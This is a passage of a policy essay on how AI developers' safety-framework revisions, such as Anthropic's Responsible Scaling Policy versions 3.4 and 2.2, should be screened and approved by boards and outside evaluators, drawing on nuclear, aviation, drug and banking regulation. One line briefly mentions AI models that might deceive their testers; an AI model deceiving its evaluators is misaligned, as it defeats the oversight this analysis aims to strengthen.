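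A paid auditor has a different temptation because its next contract may depend on whether the client liked its last answer. Anthropic's terms exclude reviewers whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, but an auditor that gets 40% of its income from AI developers could still lose a lot of income by displeasing them. METR receives access and tokens (credits for using models) from several developers, and these are valuable to a research group even though they aren't cash.

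METR's recent record suggests that an evaluator can resist this temptation. It rejected Anthropic's reasoning in May 2026, and Anthropic gave it wider access in October. But this evidence covers only one evaluator and one company, and a refusal that delayed a profitable launch would test the relationship far more than a critical report has.

New York's method of payment would help. Each large developer must pay a share of the new office's operating costs, so a company can't punish an unwelcome decision by withholding its share. Private auditing could work the same way if developers paid into a common fund and somebody else, such as the Trust or a group of outside trustees, chose the auditor for a fixed term. Publishing evidence is a further check because, as Cotra argues, other scientists can judge an evaluator's competence only if they can see its methods and data. Anthropic's redactions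 in November limit how much they can see.

Governments may also disagree. Suppose AISI accepts a new threshold for cyberattacks and the EU AI Office objects. If every government had to agree, each could hold up the change for reasons that have little to do with safety. If any one approval were enough, the company would soon learn which government was easiest to persuade and seek approval there.

The company should instead name one approver for each finding before it proposes any edit, and changing the approver should need approval under question 8. Other governments would receive the same notice and could use their own legal powers. If governments disagree about a filter on a public model, the company could apply the stricter rule in Europe and the looser one elsewhere. It can't do that with the number of people who must authorise each copy of a model, because a thief could steal a copy in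 one country and use it in another. In that case, the stricter rule should apply everywhere until the governments agree.

Secrecy could rule out some outside approvers. Anthropic lists export controls and national security restrictions among its reasons for redacting reports. An American company might be unable to show a British institute the facts it needs, in which case CAISI would have to take over.

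### What a contract can do without a law

A developer could give an outside evaluator the power to refuse changes before any government has that power. It could sign a contract promising not to put certain edits into effect until a named evaluator approves them in writing. Anthropic's policy suggests that, until governments regulate, independent bodies might enforce standards on developers through "voluntary mechanisms". However, a developer can cancel a contract, break it or let it run out.

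Several terms would make that harder.

- The company must give 12 months' notice to end the contract, and the approver keeps all its powers until then. Cancelling would therefore come too late to help a launch planned for next month.
- The approver can ask a court to stop an edit, with legal costs paid from a fund that the company fills in advance. A small nonprofit couldn't otherwise afford to sue a company of Anthropic's size.
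- A second party, such as the Trust or the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, can enforce the contract if the approver is too friendly or too timid to do so.
- The approver can see any record relevant to the edit and has 30 days to answer before its named substitute takes over.
- The approver can publish every refusal and say whether the company obeyed it.

An American developer could also use state law to strengthen the promise. From January 2027, New York will require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish and will forbid materially false statements about their compliance. If a company wrote the approval rule into the framework covered by the law, ignoring a refusal would probably break the law as well as the contract. Deleting the rule without approval would too, if the rule applied to its own deletion. Anthropic would have to put the rule in its separate compliance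 framework, because it calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

No one has tried to enforce an approval rule under the New York law, and a court might decide that the law wasn't meant to cover such rules. A fine of a few million dollars wouldn't deter a company worth hundreds of billions. A public finding that the company broke its own safety rule might deter it, particularly if it had told investors that it followed the rule.

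The larger difficulty is that signing is voluntary. A company that accepts an outsider's refusal to approve a change may move more slowly than a rival that doesn't, and it will be tempted to leave when the contract comes up for renewal. The disadvantage would be smaller if rivals signed the same contract. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies have already pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Four of the largest developers also took part in the pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so rivals will sometimes admit the same outsider. But METR didn't design that pilot to hold them to account, and companies give up much less by admitting an evaluator than by obeying one.

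A developer that wants to start small could begin by requiring outside approval for edits that weaken its tests, which specialist evaluators already have the skill to judge. Contracts covering changes to thresholds and safeguards could follow once the company and the evaluator know how long a decision takes. The first contract should also cover the rules for revising the framework, because otherwise the company could end the trial as soon as it got a decision it didn't like.

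## Set the thresholds so that important edits are caught and small ones move

Directors and outside evaluators can examine only a limited number of edits properly. Reviewing an edit takes expert time and delays it, even if it is an improvement. The developer therefore needs a way to decide which edits are worth the time and delay.

An edit should need approval when

*p* × *L* × *s* > *c*.

Here *p* is the chance that the edit is a harmful weakening, *L* is the expected loss if it is, and *s* is the share of that loss that a review would prevent. The downside of a review, *c*, includes the reviewers' time, the delay and the risk that they wrongly refuse a good edit.

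Suppose a review costs $100,000, the edit has a one-in-five chance of being a harmful weakening, and a review would prevent half the resulting loss. Requiring approval is worthwhile if the expected loss from a harmful weakening is more than $1 million, because 0.2 × $1 million × 0.5 = $100,000.

If a reviewer can't see the test results or never refuses anything, *s* is close to zero. Sending that reviewer more edits then does little good, however dangerous the edits are, and the developer needs a better reviewer instead.

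The formula, like the four tests for choosing a path, is meant for setting the default paths and correcting them later, not for scoring each edit.

### Rough ranges for the loss

People disagree most about *L*. Some think AI could plausibly kill millions, while others expect a bad edit to cause an embarrassing news story. They may also be counting different losses. A company naturally thinks of its own revenue and reputation, but other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, so *L* should include everyone's losses.

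A developer can often decide without settling on an exact figure. It can check whether the lowest and highest figures that reasonable people would defend lead to the same decision. The figures in this table are invented.

| Edit | *p* | *L* | *s* | *p* × *L* × *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One employee, instead of two, authorises each copy of a model. | 0.2 to 0.5 | $2 million to $1 billion | 0.5 to 0.8 | $200,000 to $400 million |
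| The company retests released models every six months instead of three. | 0.1 to 0.3 | $100,000 to $100 million | 0.3 to 0.6 | $3,000 to $18 million |
| A routine report comes out a week later. | 0.05 to 0.2 | $1,000 to $50,000 | 0.5 to 0.8 | $25 to $8,000 |

The low estimate of $2 million for copying a model would be right if the edit added a 1-in-500 chance of a theft that cost $1 billion. Each review costs $100,000, so even this estimate justifies requiring approval for that edit. The late report doesn't justify it even at the highest estimate.

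The edit on retesting could fall on either side of the approval threshold. The developer should look for a fact that narrows the range, such as how close its released models are to a danger threshold. If it can't find one in time, it should require approval if the harm would be irreversible and otherwise give advance notice.

When time is short, reviewers should start with the edits where an hour of review prevents the most loss. Someone who thinks a bad edit could contribute to human extinction might set *L* so high that even a corrected comma seems to need approval, but reviewing the comma leaves less time for safeguards. People can agree on which edits to review first even if one values the worst case at a billion dollars and another at a trillion, as long as they agree roughly how much worse one edit is than another.

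### Two screens for the same hundred edits

Nobody knows in advance which edits are important, so the developer has to rely on its screening test, which will misclassify some. A developer might make 100 edits a year, five of them important enough to need review. It can apply the eight questions broadly, flagging anything doubtful, or narrowly, flagging only clear cases.

| | Broad screen | Narrow screen |
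|---|---|---|
| Important edits flagged | 90% of 5 = 4.5 | 80% of 5 = 4 |
| Other edits wrongly flagged | 20% of 95 = 19 | 5% of 95 = 4.75 |
| Total sent to review | 23.5 | 8.75 |
| Important edits missed | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share of reviewed edits that are important | 19% | 46% |

These are yearly averages, so missing 0.5 important edits means missing one every two years. The broad screen sends 14.75 more edits to review each year and catches 0.5 more important ones, which is 29.5 extra reviews for each additional important edit caught.

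If each review costs $100,000, the broad screen is better when reviewing an important edit prevents more than $2.95 million in losses on average. Losses that large are plausible for a developer whose important edits concern weapons or the theft of models. If the edits mostly concern the timing of reports, the narrow screen is better.

This assumes that reviewers work equally well under both screens, but they may not have time to. If they have 235 hours a year, they can spend ten hours on each edit under the broad screen and nearly 27 under the narrow one. If a 27-hour review prevents 80% of the loss, a ten-hour review has to prevent at least 71% for the broad screen to do as well. If it prevents less, the company would be safer sending fewer edits to review, even though it would miss more of the important ones.

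A quick second reading may be better than either screen alone. Someone who didn't do the first screening could spend an hour on each of the 23.5 edits that the broad screen flags. If that person clears 80% of the false alarms and wrongly clears 5% of the important edits, about eight edits go to full review and the company misses 0.7 important ones. Both figures are lower than for the narrow screen, but the second reader spends about 24 hours a year on the work. The benefit shrinks if both readers tend to make the same mistakes.

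Outsiders who monitor frameworks have a similar problem. Software that compares two versions of a web page flags a new menu or a moved comma the same way it flags a deleted duty. Researchers who get many alerts about trivial changes may stop opening them and miss an important one. Public trackers would be more useful if they separated changes of meaning from changes of layout, and developers could help by publishing their screening answers in machine-readable form.

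### Random checks of the log

Every screen misses something, so somebody should check a random sample of the entries that went straight into the periodic log. If 5% of a large log is misfiled, the chance that a check of 20 entries finds at least one mistake is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The checker would have to read 59 entries to raise the chance to 95%. The sample also has to be random, because a company that chooses the entries can leave out any that would look bad.

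Finding no mistakes in a sample of 20 log entries is only mildly reassuring. Even if 14% of the log were misfiled, a sample that size would contain no mistakes about 5% of the time. Rarer mistakes are even harder to find. Under the narrow screen above, about 91 edits a year go in the log and on average one of them is important, so checking 20 would find it only about 22% of the time.

Random checks are therefore more likely to show that a screen works badly in general than to find the one edit that matters. The overseer should also read every logged edit to a definition, threshold or safeguard, however harmless the answers look. This is manageable because there won't be many such edits.

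The formula also depends on the checker recognising every mistake in the sample. If the checker recognises only 70% of them, the chance of finding one falls from 64% to about 51%. At the San Onofre nuclear plant in California, inspectors selected the right file but saw nothing wrong.

### Did the sorting fail at San Onofre?

Southern California Edison, the plant's operator, installed new steam generators in one reactor in January 2010 and in another a year later. Steam generators carry heat out of a reactor through thin metal tubes. According to Utility Dive, a trade news site, the new tubes used an alloy that resists corrosion better but transfers about 10% less heat, so the new generators were larger and had more tubes.

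The operator evaluated the replacement under section 50.59 and concluded that the new design didn't need a licence amendment. Only some related changes to the plant's technical specifications, such as the criteria for repairing tubes, needed amendments. NRC inspectors reviewed the evaluation in 2009 and raised no issues.

On 31 January 2012, one of the newer generators leaked. *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015), a review by NRC staff, reports the operator's estimate that a member of the public received about one two-millionth of the annual radiation limit. But according to an NRC inspection report, more than 100 tubes had worn against each other, and eight failed pressure tests. The generators had run for less than one operating cycle. In June 2013 the operator announced that it would close both reactors permanently.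 Utility Dive reported that the closure would cost the plant's owners more than $1.4 billion.

Officials disagreed about whether the change should have gone to the NRC first. *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), a report by the NRC's Office of the Inspector General, found that inspectors had missed opportunities in 2009 to notice weaknesses in the operator's paperwork. At least 14 methods of analysis in the plant's safety report had changed, and the operator's screening mentioned none of them. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*, a former deputy head of the NRC's regional office told the Inspector General's office that the operator should have requested an amendment, and he or she thought the NRC would have rejected the design.

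The NRC staff reached a different conclusion. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, had petitioned the agency, arguing that the operator broke the rule by replacing the generators without an amendment. In the NRC's *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*, issued in October 2015, the director of reactor regulation found that the operator's decision was consistent with section 50.59. The staff had found one minor violation, in which the operator switched to a different computer program for calculating stresses without properly documenting that the NRC had already approved it for that purpose. The staff decided that it didn't need to establish conclusively whether the watchdog's other points would have required an amendment.

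Dapas and colleagues argue that the dispute was unrelated to the cause of the leak. The designers had miscalculated the flow of steam and water inside the generators, and nobody recognised the error at the time. Section 50.59 only determines which changes need the regulator's prior approval, and the operator is supposed to have verified the design before applying it.

That is a fair account of the rule, but it doesn't show that an NRC review would have been useless. Screening relies on the designers' own analysis, so a design error can make a dangerous change look routine. The operator's estimate of *p* was too low because of the same mistake a reviewer might have found. The former official evidently thought *s* was high. Nobody can test that now, and people who know how a design failed tend to overestimate how easily they would have spotted the flaw.

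Whether the sorting failed also depends on whose losses count. The NRC's job is to protect the public from radiation, which did very little harm here, but the owners lost a power station.

An AI developer's screening record should list every provision that an edit affects, since a reviewer can't question changes that the record leaves out. A complete replacement of a major safeguard or test should go to an approver even if its author finds no weakening. European bank regulators have kept a similar requirement while relaxing others. Under the European Banking Authority's *Final Report on RTS on Assessing Materiality of IRB Model Changes* (2026), a complete redesign of a bank's risk model would still need permission, whatever its numerical effect.

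### An edit that grew after the screening

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a change becomes more dangerous after the regulator has decided how closely to review it. The aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, could push its nose down. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) early on that MCAS would rarely activate, so the agency didn't review it in detail. In 2016 Boeing made the software more powerful but sent the FAA no documents about the change. The agency's flight-test staff knew about it, but key engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not. MCAS pushed the nose down in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

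The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that process had gaps. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American experts and nine other aviation authorities, concluded in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the rule for modified aircraft handled separate changes well but not their cumulative effects.

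A screening answer for an AI framework should therefore apply only to the exact text and facts that the checker saw. If the author later strengthens an exception, or the company starts using it for a more capable model, someone should screen it again. The company should also tell the people who approved the edit about the change, because in Boeing's case it wasn't enough that somebody at the agency knew.

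### What slow approval costs

Drug companies have measured the opposite failure, in which changes wait too long for approval. *Approaches to Design an Efficient, Predictable Global Post-approval Change Management System* (Vinther, Ramnarine and colleagues, 2024) reports figures from 18 large companies on 146,550 approvals of changes to how they make or test medicines, all of which needed a national regulator's approval first. About 28% of the approvals took more than six months, the longest period the World Health Organization recommends for major changes to vaccines. Only one of 156 countries approved every change within six months.

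Delays add up when many regulators have to approve the same change. Getting approval in every country usually takes three to five years, and until then the company has to make both the old and new versions. One author recalls producing 83 batches of a vaccine in a year to 55 different specifications. This supports naming one outside approver for each finding on an AI framework, instead of requiring several governments to agree.

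An informal survey of major vaccine makers found that regulators eventually approved more than 99% of these changes. Vinther and colleagues represent the companies' quality departments, so they have an interest in lighter review, but the figure suggests that reviewers rarely find a reason to refuse. Review may still prevent bad changes, because companies may drop them or never propose them, knowing that a regulator will look.

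Banks can also wait a long time for approval. UK Finance, a trade body, surveyed a small sample of British lenders, and 78% said it took more than 18 months to get approval to use their own credit-risk models. This figure covers approval of the models themselves, so approval of a change to an existing model may be faster.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises large banks in the euro area, plans to shorten the wait while keeping the check. In March, ECB (2026) announced that from 1 October banks could start using most revised models shortly after filing a complete application, if their own control staff confirmed that the model met the rules. But until ECB inspectors have examined the new model, the bank's risk weights, which help determine how much capital it must hold, can't fall below 98% of their current level. If the old model gave a loan a weight of 50% and the new one gives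 40%, the bank has to use 49% until the inspection. The ECB can still make banks wait in sensitive cases.

AI developers could copy this for changes to tests. A company could start using a new test at once and act on any new danger it revealed. If the new test made a model look safer than the old test did, the company would keep the safeguards that the old result required until an approver had checked the new test. The company would therefore gain nothing from choosing an easier test. This wouldn't work for an edit that deletes a safeguard, because the benefit and the danger would both begin as soon as the safeguard was removed.

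### Splitting one change into many

Any threshold gives authors a reason to keep their edits just below it. Suppose an edit would cause an expected loss of $400,000 that a review could prevent, and each review costs $100,000. The edit clearly needs approval. If an author splits it into five equal edits, each has an expected loss of $80,000, which is less than a review costs, so none of them needs approval.

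The checker should add together edits that change the same provision or serve the same purpose within 12 months, and choose the approval path based on the total. Authors should also have to declare any related edits they are planning. If a fifth edit takes the total over the threshold, the approver should review all five and be able to reverse the earlier ones.

This will sometimes inconvenience a company that is learning in good faith. It may make a small change in January, find in April that it needs another, and discover in July that the two together require approval. That seems acceptable because the earlier edits stay in force during the review unless the approver finds a reason to suspend them.

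### Hiding one change in a large rewrite

In a large rewrite, even experts can struggle to find the change that matters. The Joint Authorities Technical Review similarly struggled to tell whether Boeing's MCAS software met the rules, because the paperwork was so extensive and fragmented. Boeing also never evaluated MCAS as one complete function in its certification documents.

A developer can make a rewrite much easier to check by doing it in two steps. It would first publish a reorganised text that changes no meaning, then publish the changes of meaning as separate edits to that text. For the same reason, programmers often tidy their code in one step and change what it does in another. Someone still has to check the first step for missing duties, but any missing duty is then an error for the developer to correct.

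Deletions need particular care. *Proposed Regulatory Guidance Related to Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (Thompson, 1997) set out the NRC staff's position that nuclear operators could remove material from a safety report only if a change to the plant or its procedures had made it out of date, not just because they considered it unneeded or unimportant. The equivalent for an AI framework would be to treat any unexplained deletion in a rewrite as a "yes" until the author gives a reason other than shortening the document.

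### Drift across versions

Small changes can also add up over years without anybody planning it. Measuring each edit against the last approved version helps, but people can easily use the wrong baseline. After San Onofre, the NRC staff noticed a misleading sentence in the industry's guidance on section 50.59, which the agency had endorsed. Operators could have read it as letting them compare a new method of analysis with its previous revision, when they should have compared it with the method in the plant's safety report. A method could then have moved far from the one in the report through a series of revisions, each giving almost the same results as the last.

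The safety report can also become outdated as the plant changes. World Nuclear News reports that San Onofre's didn't reflect many changes made to the old steam generators over 25 years. The plant's operator sent the NRC six updates in a decade, and agency staff documented reviews of only two.

A framework can drift even when every change is approved. If a board approves four successive 10% cuts to a testing budget, about 66% of the original budget remains. Each cut may have been reasonable, but each is measured against the budget left by the one before. Once a year, somebody should compare the current framework with the first version that an outside body reviewed, and tell the board how much it has changed in total.

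A company's practice can drift from its safety framework while the text stays the same. Nuclear operators have to review an unrepaired defect as a change. Thompson described the NRC staff's view that this duty begins once the operator misses the first available opportunity to repair the defect. An AI company could set a similar limit. For example, if it misses a testing deadline twice in a row, it should either propose a new deadline or explain how it will meet the old one.

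### The case for flexibility, and a reply

Defenders of Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite would say that all this makes it too hard to correct a bad rule. They argue that nobody can predict AI well enough to write good binding commitments years ahead. The old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves once models reached its next thresholds, which the company's leaders thought could well happen within two years. The defenders saw no way to build it that quickly without something like a pause in development, possibly for years, and they didn't think a pause by one company would make the world safer while its rivals carried on.

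They also think the old rules did harm. The rules put pressure on staff not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, and they drew some security work into the measures the policy emphasised, when ordinary security improvements might have done more good. And if people treat every loosening as a betrayal, companies will make weaker promises to begin with. On this view, outsiders should judge each change on its merits, without a strong presumption against change.

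Much of this is persuasive, and the formula can account for it. The harm that a bad rule does while it waits for review is part of *c*, and so is the chance that an approver wrongly keeps it. This is a good reason to let minor edits through quickly, and also a reason to choose approvers who will accept "this duty is impossible to meet" as an argument if the company can show that it's true.

It is a much weaker reason for letting a company drop a commitment to pause on its own authority. The people deciding whether crossing the threshold should still have consequences would be the same people who decide whether it has been crossed. With the same launch at stake, they would face the same pressure that the defenders describe. An outside approver would also judge the change on its merits, which is what the defenders want.

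A 30-day review would also have added little delay, since supporters inside the company had already been pushing for the rewrite for about a year. The defenders themselves say that waiting until the last possible moment would have sent a worse signal to other companies. A developer that expects a rule to become unworkable should propose the change early, when a month's wait does little harm and no particular model depends on the decision.

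The two sides still disagree about what should happen if the approver says no. A defender of flexibility would want the company to be able to make the change anyway and explain publicly why. That would reduce the harm from a mistaken refusal, but it would leave the approver with only an advisory role just when the company most wanted to ignore the advice. A better safeguard against mistaken refusals is to let the company apply again as soon as it has new evidence, with the named substitute deciding the second time.

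### When to reset the thresholds

The first thresholds will be guesses, and the records of the first year should show where they are wrong.

| Sign | Likely problem | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers accept nearly every edit of one kind without changes. | The review may add little. | Try advance notice for that kind of edit for six months. |
| Reviewers often miss their deadlines. | They have too many edits or too few staff. | Hire more reviewers, or move the least dangerous kind of edit to a lower path. |
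| Random checks find more than one misfiled entry in 20. | The screen misses too much. | Recheck the whole log and apply the questions more broadly. |
| Two checkers often answer the same question differently. | The question is unclear. | Reword it and add examples. |
| Many edits stop just short of a numerical allowance. | Authors are writing edits to fit the limit. | Reduce the allowance. |
| An incident results from an edit in the log. | Somebody underestimated *p* or *L*. | Move that kind of edit to a higher path. |

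A high approval rate is the hardest of these signs to interpret, because the prospect of review may deter bad edits. The developer should also count the edits that authors withdrew or rewrote before a decision. If an approver accepted all 20 edits of one kind, but authors had rewritten six of them after the approver's questions, the review was useful.

An overseer can also judge its thresholds by how it spends its time. The ECB carried out 74 on-site investigations of banks' models in 2025. Banks' requests for approval triggered more than 90% of them, which left few for models that the ECB itself was worried about. An AI overseer that spends nearly all its time on edits that companies submit should ask for fewer of them, so that it has time to look for edits that companies didn't submit.

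Any lasting change to the thresholds needs outside approval, since it alters the rules for revision. But the developer shouldn't go long without rechecking them. EU bank regulators drew on about ten years of experience before proposing to relax their 2014 rules, and AI companies' models will change much more in that time. If a new model can do ten times as much damage as the last one, the expected preventable loss from a given kind of edit might rise from $20,000 to $200,000, so that edit would now need a $100,000 review. The developer should therefore recheck its thresholds whenever a model reaches a new level of dangerous capability, even if nobody has edited the framework since the last review.

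## Worked example: sending one real revision down the four paths

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026. It makes a good test case because it includes both a new danger threshold and typo corrections. Anthropic lists five changes in the changelog and mentions the corrections at the end. It describes two of the five as new requirements, but only one adds to the company's obligations. The other lets the company share its full risk reports with fewer people.

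The checker would start from a marked-up comparison of versions 3.3 and 3.4. The old wording quoted below is from version 3.1, because Anthropic records no change to these passages in 3.2 or 3.3.

A reviewer who relied on the changelog alone would miss a change to the rules for risk reports. In version 3.1, a report had to include a model used only inside the company if it could add significant risk under any of the policy's thresholds. By version 3.4, only extra risk from misaligned models or automated research counts, so the company could leave out an internal model that added only to the danger of biological weapons. No changelog entry mentions this, and the closest, for version 3.3, is "refines our approach to off-cycle updates". If the change was made in version 3.4, it is another edit for which the answer to question 5, on coverage, is "yes".

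### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic can meet this threshold in two ways, and version 3.4 changed the one based on the pace of progress. Under the old wording, AI capabilities had to improve at double "the rate we'd expect" without significant help from AI. Under the new wording, they must also improve at double the fastest rate the company has observed without such help, over at least three generations of models.

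Suppose computer chips are scarce, so progress without AI's help would now be 3 units a year. AI's help raises it to 6, the same as the fastest rate before AI began to help. Under the old wording, the company has met the threshold, because 6 is double 3. Under the new wording, progress would have to reach 12, double the earlier peak.

The same passage contains a second change that isn't in the changelog. The threshold depended on whether the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration" in the old text, but depends on whether it "seems likely to" do so in the new one. Anthropic could have adopted either change without the other, so they are separate edits, and both make the threshold harder to meet.

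Each edit therefore gets a "yes" to question 1. Each also gets a "yes" to questions 5 (coverage) and 6 (what people see), because the threshold defines which models are "highly capable". Fewer models would trigger a compulsory external review, and outside reviewers would see the nearly complete report less often.

Question 7, on weakened duties, is harder. In an appendix, Anthropic promises to delay development in certain situations involving a highly capable model, for example if the company is clearly ahead of its competitors and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The edits don't change that promise, but they make it apply later. The answer is "unclear", which counts as a "yes". The other four answers are "no", and both edits need outside approval.

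Anthropic has a good reason for the change. It wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. If AI's help only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, progress may stay steady rather than accelerate. The new comparison also relies partly on past results, which are easier to check than a guess about what would have happened without AI.

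The best argument for board approval alone is that the old text never covered steady progress, since it also required a trend that could lead to greater acceleration. Directors would then be correcting a badly worded rule. But a reader could just as easily take "could" to include a steady trend, so the answer to question 1 would be "unclear" at best, and the path would be the same.

A mistake here could be serious. A month before the revision, Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that AI able to build its own successors "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The measured pace was also nearing the threshold. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimated that making researchers four times as fast would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, though the author thought it very unlikely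 that Anthropic had got that far. In August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

When a company is this close to a threshold, the choice of comparison can determine whether it has crossed. An outside approver should have asked whether any current model was over the old threshold but under the new one, because Anthropic has published nothing that settles the question. If one was, the edit removed a required external review of the redacted August report.

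### Who may read the full report

Anthropic used to share unredacted risk reports with all "regular-clearance staff". It now promises to share them with "at least 200" employees, while the rest of those staff get a version with minimal redactions. The answer is "yes" to question 6 and "no" to the others, so the edit needs advance notice.

The company's reasons are its growth and the sensitivity of some details. Both are fair, because it is hard to keep a secret shared with thousands of people.

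One argument for board approval is that the policy relies on these readers. Anthropic points out that many employees will see the unredacted report and can object if the public version leaves out too much. Their complaints could prompt a finding that a report is significantly redacted, which is one of the two conditions for a mandatory external review. The policy doesn't specify who chooses the 200, and the number doesn't have to rise as the company grows. It would be 10% of a workforce of 2,000 but 2% of a workforce of 10,000.

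Even so, the edit doesn't meet the condition for moving up. Outside researchers never had the unredacted report, so they can judge the company's conclusions as well as before. Anthropic could argue for the periodic log instead, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust still receives the report and the hidden details might help an attacker. But the changelog describes the information only as "highly sensitive", which could also mean trade secrets. Without a better explanation, the edit should stay on advance notice.

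### A report that can be a month out of date

A risk report used to cover all models available to the public "at the time of its publication". Under version 3.4, it covers those available on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic used all 30 days the first time. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) dates the next report to 14 August, and that report's coverage date was 15 July.

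Anthropic wants its risk reports to be more thorough than the system cards it publishes with new models, and doesn't want to rewrite them for last-minute developments. This is plausible, since the August report ran to 186 pages. But Mowshowitz said that a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier and now seemed like quite a while.

Under the old rule, a model released on 16 July would have been in the August report, 29 days later. Under the new rule, it can wait for the following report, which may come as late as mid-February, about seven months after the release. The old rule also allowed long waits, because a model released the day after one report could wait six months for the next. The edit therefore adds about a month to the longest possible wait, but it adds far more for a model released between the coverage date and publication.

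The answer to question 5 is "yes", and Anthropic itself writes that the edit "adjusts the scope" of the reports. The answer to question 6 is also "yes", because readers get older information. The edit could move down from outside approval to board approval if an equally binding public document covered what it removes. The policy comes close to this, because Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. However, that analysis doesn't have to go to an external reviewer, even if the model is highly capable and the analysis is heavily redacted. The edit therefore still needs outside approval, but Anthropic could bring it down to board approval by extending external review to those analyses.

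A critic could fairly call this excessive. The same safeguards still apply to the new model, and outsiders only learn about it later, so 30 days' notice might be enough.

### One outside reviewer or several

When a redacted report covers a highly capable model, Anthropic must complete "a full external review process" with at least one outside reviewer. Version 3.4 keeps that sentence but adds, in what Anthropic calls a clarification, that the company "may choose to split the review process" according to reviewers' expertise. Each section must be seen by at least one reviewer.

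Readers of the old text could reasonably have thought either that one reviewer had to examine everything or that splitting the work was already allowed. The answer to question 6 is therefore "unclear", because each reviewer may now see less. The other answers are "no", so the edit would normally need only advance notice. But Anthropic also wants reviewers to comment on "the overall level of risk", and someone who has read only the section on biological weapons can't do that. If no outsider reads the whole report, nobody outside the company can properly test its main conclusion, so the edit meets the condition for moving up to board approval.

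The argument for using the log is that specialists will probably do a better job, since few people understand both virology and the ways an AI model might deceive its testers. Review by section also has a precedent, because METR reviewed only the section on automated research in the February report. If Anthropic promised that at least one reviewer would read the whole report, the answer to question 6 would be "no", and Anthropic could use specialists without a board vote.

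### Two edits for the log

Anthropic now promises to "disclose the existence of each redaction" in the public version of a risk report, and aims to give a brief justification. The answer to all eight questions is "no". The company says its previous report already met this standard, so the revision makes an existing practice a requirement. Advance notice would have let outsiders ask for more, such as an indication of how much text was removed, or the same disclosure in the version that most staff read. They can still ask for these changes, and there would be no benefit in delaying a useful requirement for a month.

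The log should also list each typing and formatting correction. Someone skimming the threshold passage might have mistaken the change from "could" to "seems likely to" for a stylistic improvement.

### What the revision would have needed

| Edit | Answers other than "no" | Path | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold: add a second comparison | 1, 5 and 6: yes; 7: unclear | Outside approval | The board, a specialist evaluator and a body with an enforceable right to refuse |
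| Threshold: "seems likely to" replaces "could" | 1, 5 and 6: yes; 7: unclear | Outside approval | The same three |
| Full report for at least 200 employees | 6: yes | Advance notice | Nobody, unless the overseer moves it |
| Coverage date | 5 and 6: yes | Outside approval | The board and a specialist evaluator |
| Divided external review | 6: unclear | Board approval | The board |
| Disclosure of redactions | None | Periodic log | Nobody |
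| Typing and formatting corrections | None | Periodic log | Nobody |

The board would have voted on four edits. The outside evaluator would have made three decisions, and the outside body with a right to refuse would have made two. One edit would have needed 30 days' notice. Two entries would have gone into the log immediately, and five more would have followed as the other edits took effect. Not counting the corrections, the checker would have given 48 answers: nine "yes", three "unclear" and 36 "no", with a short reason for each "no".

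An outside approver has 30 days to answer, and directors should get their paper a week before they vote. If the directors' week started after those 30 days, edits proposed on 8 July could have taken effect on 14 August, the day Anthropic published its risk report. Staff would have prepared that report without knowing which threshold or coverage rule would apply. To have everything in force by 8 July, the company would have had to propose the edits that need outside approval by 1 June, six days after version 3.3 took effect. That would have been awkward, but the split review could have gone ahead after about a week, and the new duty on redactions immediately.

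Anthropic's own rules required the board to approve the whole revision, but didn't require outside approval or a notice period. The proposed procedure would therefore have removed the need for board approval of three items and added outside scrutiny of three others.

The changelog doesn't show what the Trust advised, whether the directors voted on each change separately, whether anyone objected, or which models the new threshold would affect. Anthropic's rules don't require it to publish any of this, so the omissions weren't a breach. But an outsider can't tell whether the directors reviewed the threshold closely or simply approved it along with the minor corrections.

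### A "minor revision" eight days before a launch

Version 2.2, which Anthropic called "a minor revision", took effect on 14 May 2025. It changed one footnote in the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against theft of models that might help people make dangerous weapons.

Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" in version 2.1, but only against "basic insider risk" in version 2.2. It defined basic insider risk as risk from people without access to the systems that process model weights. Anyone who had lasting access to those systems, or could request temporary access, now counted as a "sophisticated" insider and was outside the standard. An ordinary engineer could count as "sophisticated" because the definition depends only on access, not skill.

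Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on some tests related to weapons, according to Anthropic's report on the decision. In its announcement, Anthropic called the protections a precaution and explained that its policy allowed a higher standard than it was sure the model needed.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, welcomed the protections but objected to "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute". The timing shows why somebody outside Anthropic should have asked whether the company could have met the old standard, though it doesn't prove that the company would have failed.

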